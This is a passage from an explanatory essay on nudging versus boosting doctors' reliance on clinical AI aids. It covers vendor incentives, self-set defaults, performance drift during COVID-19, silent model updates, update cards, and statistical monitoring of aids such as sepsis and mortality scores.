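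Holding the policymaker to account helps somewhat. In another version of the model, the policymaker serves for three rounds and earns a reward at the end if the person's good results at least equal her bad ones, as a vendor might have its contract renewed. It always nudges in the first round. If she has had one good result and one bad one by the third, it boosts her only if

L ≥ 2η / [δ(1 − α)]

where L is the reward, η is what the policymaker expects to gain from a round of nudging, α is the chance that the person does well despite the nudge, and δ is the weight the policymaker gives to the next round compared with this one. If α is 0.3 and δ is 0.9, the reward has to be worth at least 3.2 times what a round of nudging brings in. For the policymaker to boost in the second round, after one bad result, it has to be worth about 5.7 times as much. After a good first result, it goes on nudging.

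Accountability therefore comes late, and a policymaker acting against people's interests can escape it through a run of good luck. The policymaker's incentives also depend on what is rewarded. If a hospital renews the vendor's contract when doctors use the score a lot, it rewards the vendor for nudging them. Basing renewal on how patients fare gives the vendor more reason to help doctors catch the score's mistakes.

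Hertwig and Ryall made boosts free to strengthen their result, since a real boost's cost gives a policymaker one more reason to avoid it. But their model also assumes that a boost removes the weakness the nudge depends on, which exaggerates the problem. A course on base rates doesn't stop a doctor from rushing, and even if she understands exactly how informative an alarm is, she may still leave a pre-ticked box ticked at four in the morning. A vendor could therefore teach her about base rates and keep most of its power to nudge. It would have more to lose from publishing a complete track record, which would show her the kinds of patient for whom the recommended tests seldom find anything.

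Good intentions don't solve the problem either. Hertwig and Ryall show that a well-meaning but biased policymaker can choose the same policies as one with conflicting interests. A hospital that confused the score's detection rate with the share of its alarms that are correct might tick the box in good faith.

### Letting users set their own default

Self-nudging avoids several of these problems because people set the default for themselves. They know its aim, nobody has to guess their goals, and they can change it back whenever they like. Herzog and Hertwig's example is a phone app called one sec. Users list the apps they want to use less, and one sec makes them wait a few seconds before opening any of them. After six weeks, users were opening those apps 57% less and were more satisfied with their social media use.

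These users had chosen the app because they already wanted to change. A doctor who trusts the score and ticks the box for her own night shifts is in much the same position, but one who thinks her judgment is better than the score has no reason to tick it. Self-nudging can correct underreliance caused by lapses of attention, but it does little when the cause is distrust or overconfidence.

Bovens questions whether a nudge is acceptable only when people apply it to themselves. A man who wants to eat better can use smaller plates, but he can also ask his wife to plan healthier meals, or work for an employer with a good canteen. In each case he has authorised the nudge. Bovens extends the argument to elected governments, as long as people who object can see the nudge and easily resist it.

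A hospital department could do something similar by voting to have the box ticked, with each doctor free to untick it. That would give the default more authority than a vendor's setting that nobody on the ward chose. But it matters who authorises the default. Bovens points out that when a parent plans longer family meals to get the children to eat more fruit, the parent may have gained a skill, but the children have only been nudged. Likewise, a head of department who sets a default for her staff is nudging them, not herself. The patients haven't authorised any of these arrangements.

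Hospitals could also ask for the doctor's agreement before setting a default. Herzog and Hertwig describe an experiment by Sanchayan Banerjee and colleagues with an imaginary food delivery service. The researchers asked some people to pledge to eat more sustainably before showing them a menu with the most environmentally friendly meal already selected. Of the interventions tested, this combination had the largest effect on what people intended to order. A hospital could show each doctor the score's track record, then ask her for which patients, if any, she wants the box ticked by default. She would have both the evidence and the convenience of a default, but an experiment with imaginary meals doesn't show whether she would then use the score well.

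### Four cases compared

The table compares two defaults and two track records for the sepsis score. The hospital "discloses" a default if it states beside the box who ticked it and why, how the score performed when tested, and where it tends to fail.

| | If the score is good | If the score is poor | What the doctor can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed default | She uses it more at once | She uses it more, unless the test or the stated reason exposes the problem | Who set the box, and on what evidence |
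| Undisclosed default | She uses it more at once | She uses it more | Only that the box is ticked |
| Honest track record | She uses it more if she reads the record and believes it | She uses it less if she reads the record and believes it | The evidence itself |
| Selective track record | She uses it more, even where it is weak | She may use it more | Only the evidence that someone picked for her |

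The honest track record does best on the four questions about aim, refusal, reasons and the designer's interests. Its main drawback is that patients may suffer while the doctor learns from it. The disclosed default comes close if the hospital has tested the score properly. It will influence even the doctors who never read the line beside the box, but they could find out why the default is there and object. The moral difference between the two seems small enough that a clear difference in patients' outcomes should outweigh it.

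The undisclosed default is harder to defend, even when the score is good and patients benefit, because the doctor is responsible for a decision that someone else has influenced without telling her why. If the score is poor, the hospital has also given her no figures that might lead her to question it.

The selective track record is probably the worst of the four, even though it looks most like a boost. An undisclosed default may leave the doctor's opinion of the score much as it was, so she can still learn from the score's mistakes. The vendor's brochure changes that opinion, as would a display that overstated the aid's confidence, and she can then explain the mistakes away. The poor score gets four cases in ten wrong on average. If she believes it is right 80% of the time, she will expect four or more errors in about one of every eight sets of ten patients, and may put them down to bad luck.

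## What happens to each when the aid changes?

A hospital that tests a sepsis score on 200 of its own patients before ticking the box by default learns how good the score is at that time. A year later, the hospital may see different patients or the vendor may have changed the software, but the form will still open with the box ticked. A doctor who has studied the score's track record has a similar problem, because what she learned may no longer be true of the current score.

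Drift can also improve an aid. If the vendor corrects the score's worst fault and the doctor keeps overruling it in the same cases, she now relies on it too little, even though she was right to overrule it before the correction.

### Why aids drift

An aid can become more or less accurate without anyone touching it. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, describe three ways in which this happens:

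- The cases change. For example, a model that learned from elderly patients starts to receive younger ones.
- The base rate changes, as when an outbreak makes a disease more common.
- The link between the signs and the outcome changes, so the same symptoms now point to something else.

A new base rate changes how often an alarm is right, even if the aid's error rates stay the same. In the sepsis problem, 47% of the score's alarms are right when 10% of patients have sepsis, compared with 30% when 5% have it and 67% when 20% have it. A doctor who learned that about half the alarms are false could therefore trust them too much when sepsis becomes rarer and too little when it becomes more common.

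In April 2020, after COVID-19 had changed what a fever meant, a widely used sepsis alert at the University of Michigan's hospital produced so many false alarms that the hospital's AI committee switched it off, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy, Singh and colleagues, 2021). The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that the same alert's alarms jumped across four health systems, even though the hospitals had fewer patients than before.

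People also change aids, sometimes by accident. Finlayson and colleagues warn that a routine update to a hospital's record software can alter the definition of a variable that the aid uses. A vendor may also retrain the aid on newer data, usually to improve it. But a model that learns from new cases can get worse at kinds of cases it used to handle well, such as rare conditions. Guan and colleagues call this "catastrophic forgetting". An update can therefore raise an aid's overall accuracy and still harm some patients.

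### Missed patients in Pennsylvania

The algorithm behind the Pennsylvania reminders was in daily use when the pandemic began. *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022) reports that it became substantially worse at identifying high-risk patients and did not recover during the study. Before the pandemic, according to the researchers' preprint, which covers 237,336 visits, the algorithm missed 41.0% of the cases in which a patient died within 180 days. That share rose to 57.5% from June to December 2020.

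Overall mortality was similar to before, so the patients were not much healthier. But the algorithm uses laboratory results from the previous six months, and the share of visits with no recent tests rose from 17.7% to 24.1%. In the later period, the algorithm gave an average risk of 1.5% at visits without recent tests and 14.0% at visits with them. Some of that gap is real, because doctors order more tests for sicker patients. But the algorithm could also underestimate the risk of a very ill patient who stayed at home and skipped her blood test. The researchers conclude only that the drop in testing may have contributed.

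The published paper also reports that two standard measures of quality did not fall markedly. One was calibration, which is how well the predicted risks match the rate at which patients actually die. The other was how well the algorithm ranked patients by risk. (Statisticians call this discrimination too, but it describes the aid and not the user.)

These results can fit with the rise in missed cases because the reminders depend on a cutoff. If a missing test lowers a patient's estimated risk from 12% to 9%, she drops below the 10% cutoff, even if other patients' estimates also fall and her place in the ranking stays the same. Many small falls near the cutoff could remove a lot of patients from the lists while barely changing the average across all patients. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* found something similar in models that predict death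 after surgery. In one type of model, the usual ranking measure hardly changed, but the trade-off between catching deaths and avoiding false alarms became drastically worse.

Clinicians had little chance of noticing that the algorithm was missing a larger share of deaths. The system sends a text message about each patient it flags, so they hear nothing about the ones it misses. If the lists still stopped at six names, as they did in the trial, some may not have become shorter. A clinician might later hear that an unflagged patient had died, but the algorithm had always missed some deaths, and she could not tell from one more that the rate had risen.

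The researchers did not measure how clinicians responded, but the trial's results allow a rough estimate of how many conversations the drift could have prevented. Under the nudges, clinicians held conversations at 13.5% of visits by flagged patients and 3.0% of visits by others. If those rates applied to 1,000 visits by patients who would die within 180 days, there would be about 92 conversations with 590 of the visits flagged (590 × 0.135 + 410 × 0.03), and about 75 with only 425 flagged. That is nearly a fifth fewer conversations, even with clinicians responding to reminders at the same rate.

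A boost that taught clinicians how the algorithm treats missing information might have helped here. Clinicians who knew that patients without recent tests tend to get low scores would have had a reason to look again at the patients they now saw only by video. A list of the algorithm's past mistakes would have been less useful, because video visits were almost unknown before 2020 and few of the mistakes would have involved them.

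### False alarms among US veterans

The US Veterans Health Administration scores more than five million patients for their risk of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores for each December from 2016 to 2020 with hospitalizations and deaths by the following March. The score ranks veterans against one another, and several of the agency's offices treat the top tenth as high-risk, so they flag 10% of veterans every year, however healthy veterans are as a group.

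The table combines the study's reported figures with rates calculated from its yearly counts.

| Year of score | Veterans with the outcome | Share of those the score flagged | Flags that were correct | Veterans classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.76% | 48.4% | 18.3% | 89.9% |
| 2018 | 3.89% | 47.3% | 18.4% | 89.8% |
| 2019 | 3.13% | 50.2% | 15.7% | 90.0% |
| 2020 | 2.97% | 47.8% | 14.3% | 89.9% |

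The share of correct flags fell by more than a fifth, and the lower rate of the outcome can explain nearly all of the drop. The score always flags 1,000 out of 10,000 veterans. In 2016, 376 of the 10,000 had the outcome and the score flagged 48.4% of them, or 182, so about 18% of its flags were correct. In 2020, only 297 had the outcome. If the score had still flagged 48.4% of them, or 144, then 14.4% of its flags would have been correct. The actual figure was 14.3%, so the score still flagged about the same share of the veterans who would fall ill.

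Kolla and colleagues also found that 19 of the score's inputs had shifted, including hospital stays and telehealth use. But the score drifted just as much when they rebuilt it without the suspected inputs, which fits the simpler explanation.

They connect the largest changes with the pandemic. The pandemic can hardly be the full explanation, because the sharpest fall in the base rate, from 3.89% to 3.13%, appears in outcomes from the winter of 2019–20, most of which came before the pandemic disrupted American hospitals. If ill veterans stayed away from hospital the following winter to avoid infection, some of that winter's "false" alarms correctly identified illness, even though no admission followed.

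A track record that shows only overall accuracy can hide a change in the aid. As the last column of the table shows, overall accuracy was 89.9% in both 2016 and 2020, because the score lost correct alarms but gained about as many correct all-clears. A panel showing the share of alarms that were correct would have revealed the drift, but only if it pooled many doctors' patients. By the usual statistical standards, a doctor who knew the old share was 18.3% would need about 690 flagged patients of her own to detect a fall to 14.3%.

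There is a little evidence about what clinicians did. The flags became less reliable between 2018 and 2020, but the share of flagged veterans who received palliative care hardly changed, going from 2.9% to 2.8%. Clinicians seem to have used some judgement of their own, since in both years the flagged veterans who received this care were about twice as likely to have the outcome as flagged veterans in general. But the study doesn't show that the score prompted any of these visits, and the pandemic affected who could get an appointment.

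### Updates that nobody explains

When a vendor changes an aid, its users may not know. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, offered software developers a model under the name "deepseek-chat". *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that the model behind that name went through ten documented releases over nineteen months. DeepSeek published notes on these releases, but a doctor using an adviser built on "deepseek-chat" would have seen the same name throughout.

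Abraham and Bucknall call an update "silent" if it materially changes how a system behaves and the company doesn't disclose it. They examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. None gave outsiders a way to verify that they were using the model described in the company's published safety tests. Of the seven that also ran a public chatbot, none disclosed which dated version the chatbot used. The study measures disclosure, so it can't show how often silent updates happen or how much they change the answers.

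A hospital can partly protect itself by building its adviser on a fixed, dated version of the model, an option that five of the nine companies documented. But the company may still change the safety filters or hidden instructions around the model, and will eventually retire that version.

Even an announced update can leave users confused. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes a doctor who enters a patient's details and receives one diagnosis. After an update, she enters the same details for a similar patient and receives a different one. She can't tell whether the aid has corrected an old mistake or made a new one. Hatherley calls this "update opacity", meaning that users cannot work out why the new version answers differently. A doctor who moves between two hospitals can have the same problem if each hospital updates its copy of the aid separately.

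Update opacity is a particular problem for boosts because it affects people who have learned to use an aid well. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes what they learn, in its simplest form, as a rule for which cases to trust the aid on. An update can make that rule wrong. Hatherley cites experiments by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which the joint performance of people and AI dropped sharply after an update, then recovered as people learned how the new version behaved.

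The earlier heart drug example shows how this could happen. Suppose the vendor retrains the score to account for the drug, and this makes it worse for patients over 80. None of the patients over 80 in the table takes the drug.

| Patients | Doctor right | Old version right | New version right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the drug (20) | 14 | 8 | 19 |
| Over 80 (20) | 14 | 19 | 8 |
| Everyone else (60) | 42 | 58 | 58 |
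| All (100) | 70 | 85 | 85 |

With the old version, a doctor who trusted her own judgement for patients on the drug and the score for everyone else got 91 right. If she still follows that rule after the update, as she was trained to, she gets 14 + 8 + 58 = 80 right, five fewer than a colleague who accepts everything the score recommends. She can't tell this from the score's overall accuracy. If someone told her about the change, she could follow the score for patients on the drug, trust herself for those over 80, and get 91 right again.

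A vendor can measure this kind of disruption with a "compatibility score", which Hatherley takes from Bansal and colleagues. The score is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. Here the old version was right 85 times. If the new version gets all of those right except 11 for patients over 80, its score is 74 out of 85, or 87%. A vendor could refuse to release any update that scores below some minimum, but a strict minimum would also block updates that fix many errors but introduce a few new ones.

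### Telling users about an update

Hatherley also considers "update cards", short notes for users on how an aid's performance and limits have changed. He doubts that they will help much with individual decisions, because they describe the aid in general and don't explain why it now disagrees with its earlier answer. That seems too pessimistic for the example above. A card with one sentence about the drug and one about patients over 80 would help the trained doctor make 11 more correct diagnoses in every 100, even if she never learned why the vendor's changes had that effect.

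His other worries are harder to answer. If an aid changes every other day, keeping the cards up to date is hardly practical, and reading them could overload doctors who already have a lot to take in. To avoid this, *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) proposes telling users only about changes large enough to affect how far they should rely on the aid. The threshold would depend on the user. A technician might hear about every new version, and a doctor only about those that change the score's accuracy by several points for some group of her patients. Ferrario and Hatherley argue that the law doesn't yet settle this. Under the EU's AI Act, a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system triggers a new assessment, but many smaller changes that could mislead a user do not.

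How a hospital presents an update also matters. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had 280 people correct a simple AI agent as it moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. The agent changed after each round of corrections, and most participants chose whether to keep the new version. Some saw the two versions side by side on the board they had just corrected, while others saw them on a board where the versions' scores differed most.

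When the update had made the agent worse overall, 72.7% of choices were correct in the group that saw the largest differences, compared with 42.0% in the group that saw the familiar board. The researchers had warned everyone that updates could do harm, but people still tended to assume that the agent had improved. They may have been especially hopeful because the updates were based on their own corrections, as updates to a doctor's software seldom are. Still, a hospital could easily use the better method by showing doctors a few past patients for whom the old and new versions of a score disagree, along with the true diagnoses.

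After an update, asking doctors whether they still trust the aid would be a poor substitute for observing whether they follow its advice, because their stated trust might change without affecting what they do. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, found that when an update changed an AI model's explanations, people were as likely as before to adopt its recommendations, although their stated trust and satisfaction could change.

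### A default on a declining aid

In an invented example, a doctor is right in 70% of cases on her own and her aid is right in 85%. She takes the aid's answer in 40% of cases and her own in the rest, with no sense of which of them is right. A default raises her use of the aid to 90%, and she is no better at choosing the cases. Then the aid's accuracy falls to 60%. If u is the share of cases in which she uses the aid and a is the aid's accuracy, her own accuracy is

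u × a + (1 − u) × 0.7

| | Aid right in 85% of cases | Aid right in 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| No default (uses the aid in 40%) | 76% | 66% |
| Default (uses the aid in 90%) | 83.5% | 61% |
| No aid at all | 70% | 70% |

The default adds 7.5 correct decisions per 100 while the aid is good and subtracts 5 per 100 once it is bad. It therefore does more good than harm unless the bad period lasts more than 1.5 times as long as the good one (7.5 / 5). If the aid works well for a year before it declines, the hospital would have to miss the decline for more than 18 months for the default to do more harm than good.

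This result favours defaults more than one might expect, but it depends heavily on the figures. The break-even point is the aid's original lead over the doctor divided by its later shortfall, or (0.85 − 0.7) / (0.7 − 0.6). The strength of the default's influence on her doesn't matter, because it multiplies the gain and the loss equally. If the aid's accuracy fell to 40%, a good year would offset only six bad months. If it fell to 60% but the doctor was right 80% of the time on her own, a good year would offset three. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they aren't if most of the declining aid's mistakes are missed cases of sepsis.

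With the default, the doctor's accuracy depends much more on the aid's. When the aid gains or loses ten points of accuracy, she gains or loses nine, compared with four without the default. This is an advantage when the aid improves. If an update raised the aid's accuracy from 85% to 95%, hers would rise from 83.5% to 92.5%, even if she hadn't heard about the update or didn't believe in it. Without the default, her accuracy would rise from 76% to 80%, and would improve further only if she noticed the aid was better and began to use it more.

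Removing the default when the aid gets worse brings her back only to 66%, because she still takes its advice in 40% of cases. She returns to 70% only if the hospital withdraws the aid or she learns to ignore it.

### Lifetime records and rolling records

The doctor should be able to learn from a track record to ignore the aid, but she would learn this very slowly from the most obvious kind, which shows the aid's accuracy over its whole life. Suppose the aid is right in 850 of its first 1,000 cases, and then its accuracy falls to 60%. After another 100 cases, the panel shows 910 out of 1,100, or 82.7%. The doctor would see a figure well above her own 70% and keep using an aid that is now worse than she is. The lifetime figure wouldn't fall below 70% until the aid had handled about 1,500 cases at its new accuracy.

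A rolling record, which covers only the most recent cases, reacts much faster. If it covers the last 100, it should drop below 70% after about 60 cases at the new accuracy and show about 60% after 100. But its figure is less certain. An aid that gets 60 out of 100 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 50% to 69%, and a record of only 20 cases would swing up and down by chance. The panel could show both figures, so the doctor can see whether the recent one is unusual. After an announced update, the panel should start a new record for the new version. The hospital can fill this in quickly by running the new version on old cases with known diagnoses, as long as the vendor didn't use those cases to train it.

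A doctor's mental count may be as slow to reflect a change as the lifetime record. The updating formula that Biswas and colleagues use as a benchmark gives every past outcome equal weight, which makes sense only if the aid's accuracy stays the same. Suppose a doctor starts with a weak belief that the aid is right half the time (S = 10), then sees it get 170 of 200 cases right. If its accuracy then falls to 60%, she needs about 280 more outcomes before the formula's estimate falls below 70%. At five outcomes a week, that takes more than a year. A doctor who remembers recent cases best would notice sooner but would also react to more false alarms.

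Real users may be even slower to adjust. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, people changed their rating of the AI by less than five points, or not at all, after 76.4% of outcomes. And if the hospital stops giving feedback once doctors have learned to trust the aid, the doctors will have no new results from which to learn that it has changed.

Late feedback causes a similar problem. Even a perfect rolling record for the Pennsylvania algorithm would lag by about six months, so it would have shown the first effects of the pandemic in autumn 2020.

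### What training is still worth

Training in base rates remains useful after some kinds of drift. If the veterans' agency had told its doctors that the outcome's base rate had fallen to 2.97%, a doctor who knew that the score flags a tenth of patients and catches 48.4% of cases could have worked out that only about 14.4% of flags would now be correct. She wouldn't have needed to see hundreds of her own patients first. A doctor who had only memorised that 18.3% of flags were correct would have kept using that figure.

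However, the skill depends on someone supplying the right numbers. It can't help a user who doesn't know that the base rate or the aid's error rates have changed. In the Pennsylvania clinics, a clinician who applied Bayes' rule perfectly with the old 41.0% miss rate would have been too reassured by the absence of a flag.

A more general skill is for a doctor to know that aids change and to ask when a score was last tested, whether the patients were like hers, and whether the vendor has changed it since. She can ask the same questions about every version of the score and every other aid she uses. Kolla and colleagues recommend teaching health workers about drift so that they don't rely on algorithms too much. But a doctor who already distrusts the score may take such a lesson as permission to ignore it, much as practice at finding an AI system's faults lowered people's reliance on it without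 making that reliance more appropriate. The course should therefore include aids that improved and aids that held steady.

Finlayson and colleagues also ask clinicians to watch for predictions that clash with their own judgement, and to consider whether their patients or methods have recently changed. This is sensible advice for spotting a fault like the one in the sepsis alert in 2020. It is harder to apply to underreliance, because a doctor who overrates her own judgement will often see clashes and blame the score. A clash alone is a weak reason to start overruling the score, but it is a good reason to report the case to someone who can check the score against many other cases.

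A default can make these reports rarer. A doctor who reads the ticked recommendation before examining the patient may never form an opinion of her own that could conflict with it. She may also lose some of her skill. Finlayson and colleagues mention a system for reading mammograms that radiologists came to rely on so much that they got worse at finding disease. In the invented example, she could fall back on her own 70% if the aid failed, but years of using the default might lower that figure.

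### Monitoring the aid and withdrawing the default

A default's great practical advantage is that one person can switch it off for everyone. Michigan's committee didn't have to persuade each doctor that the sepsis alert had become unreliable. Retraining 400 doctors would take weeks, and some would miss the session. But a central switch helps only if someone is monitoring the aid and has the authority to act. Ravi Parikh, who worked on both the Pennsylvania and the veterans' studies, told HMP Global Learning Network that developers of algorithms "shouldn't just deploy them and walk away", and that hospitals should set up committees to keep checking how the algorithms perform and affect patients' care.

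The monitoring can be fairly simple. Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, followed a tool in Amsterdam that predicts whether a blood culture will find bacteria. They plotted its performance every month on a control chart, a graph with limits for the variation expected from chance. The tool's performance stayed within those limits over a year and 3,035 emergency visits. The share of patients admitted to hospital fell outside the expected range during the same year, so a change in the patients does not prove that an aid has drifted.

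This is good evidence against a collapse but weaker evidence against a modest decline. The tool's monthly score for ranking patients varied between 0.68 and 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The limits have to be wide because each month had only about 34 positive cultures.

Suppose a hospital learns the true diagnosis for 200 of the sepsis score's patients each month. With an accuracy of 85%, the conventional lower limit is three standard deviations down:

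0.85 − 3 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) = 77.4%

The chart would almost certainly show a fall in accuracy to 60% in the first month. A fall to 80% would have about a 17% chance of showing up in any given month, so the hospital would typically wait around six months to detect it. A single doctor with 20 patients a month would have a lower limit of 61%, and a 58% chance of detecting even the fall to 60% in the first month. Pooling patients therefore lets a central committee detect a decline much sooner than any single doctor could, however well trained.

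The committee, unlike doctors, can also count the deaths among patients the Pennsylvania algorithm didn't flag. No reminder would reveal those deaths. The committee also doesn't have to wait 180 days to suspect a problem. From the pre-pandemic months to the later part of 2020, the share of visits with a high-risk prediction fell from 34.7% to 28.2%, while visits without recent tests became more common. The hospital's records showed both changes as they happened. The changes would not have proved that the algorithm was missing more patients, but they were a good reason to check.

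Overall accuracy can hide changes in how an aid performs. For the veterans' score, it would have stayed flat for five years. A hospital should instead track the share of alarms that are correct if it worries about needless tests, or the share of cases caught if it worries about missed patients. It should also keep recording doctors' own judgements for a sample of patients, since the default would otherwise leave it with nothing to compare the score against.

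The hospital should decide in advance what result will untick the box and who will do it. A vendor that earns a fee for each recommended test has little reason to act quickly, as does a manager who has just told the board that the score is a success. Kolla and colleagues recommend that hospitals also alert users in real time when an aid's performance is likely to affect care. These alerts matter because some doctors may be using the score in ways the committee doesn't know about, such as to decide whom to see first.

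Unticking the box may not be enough, because some doctors may go on accepting the recommendation out of habit, and others will still take some bad advice. When the score becomes less accurate than the doctors who use it, the hospital should stop showing it to them and run it in the background until its accuracy recovers.
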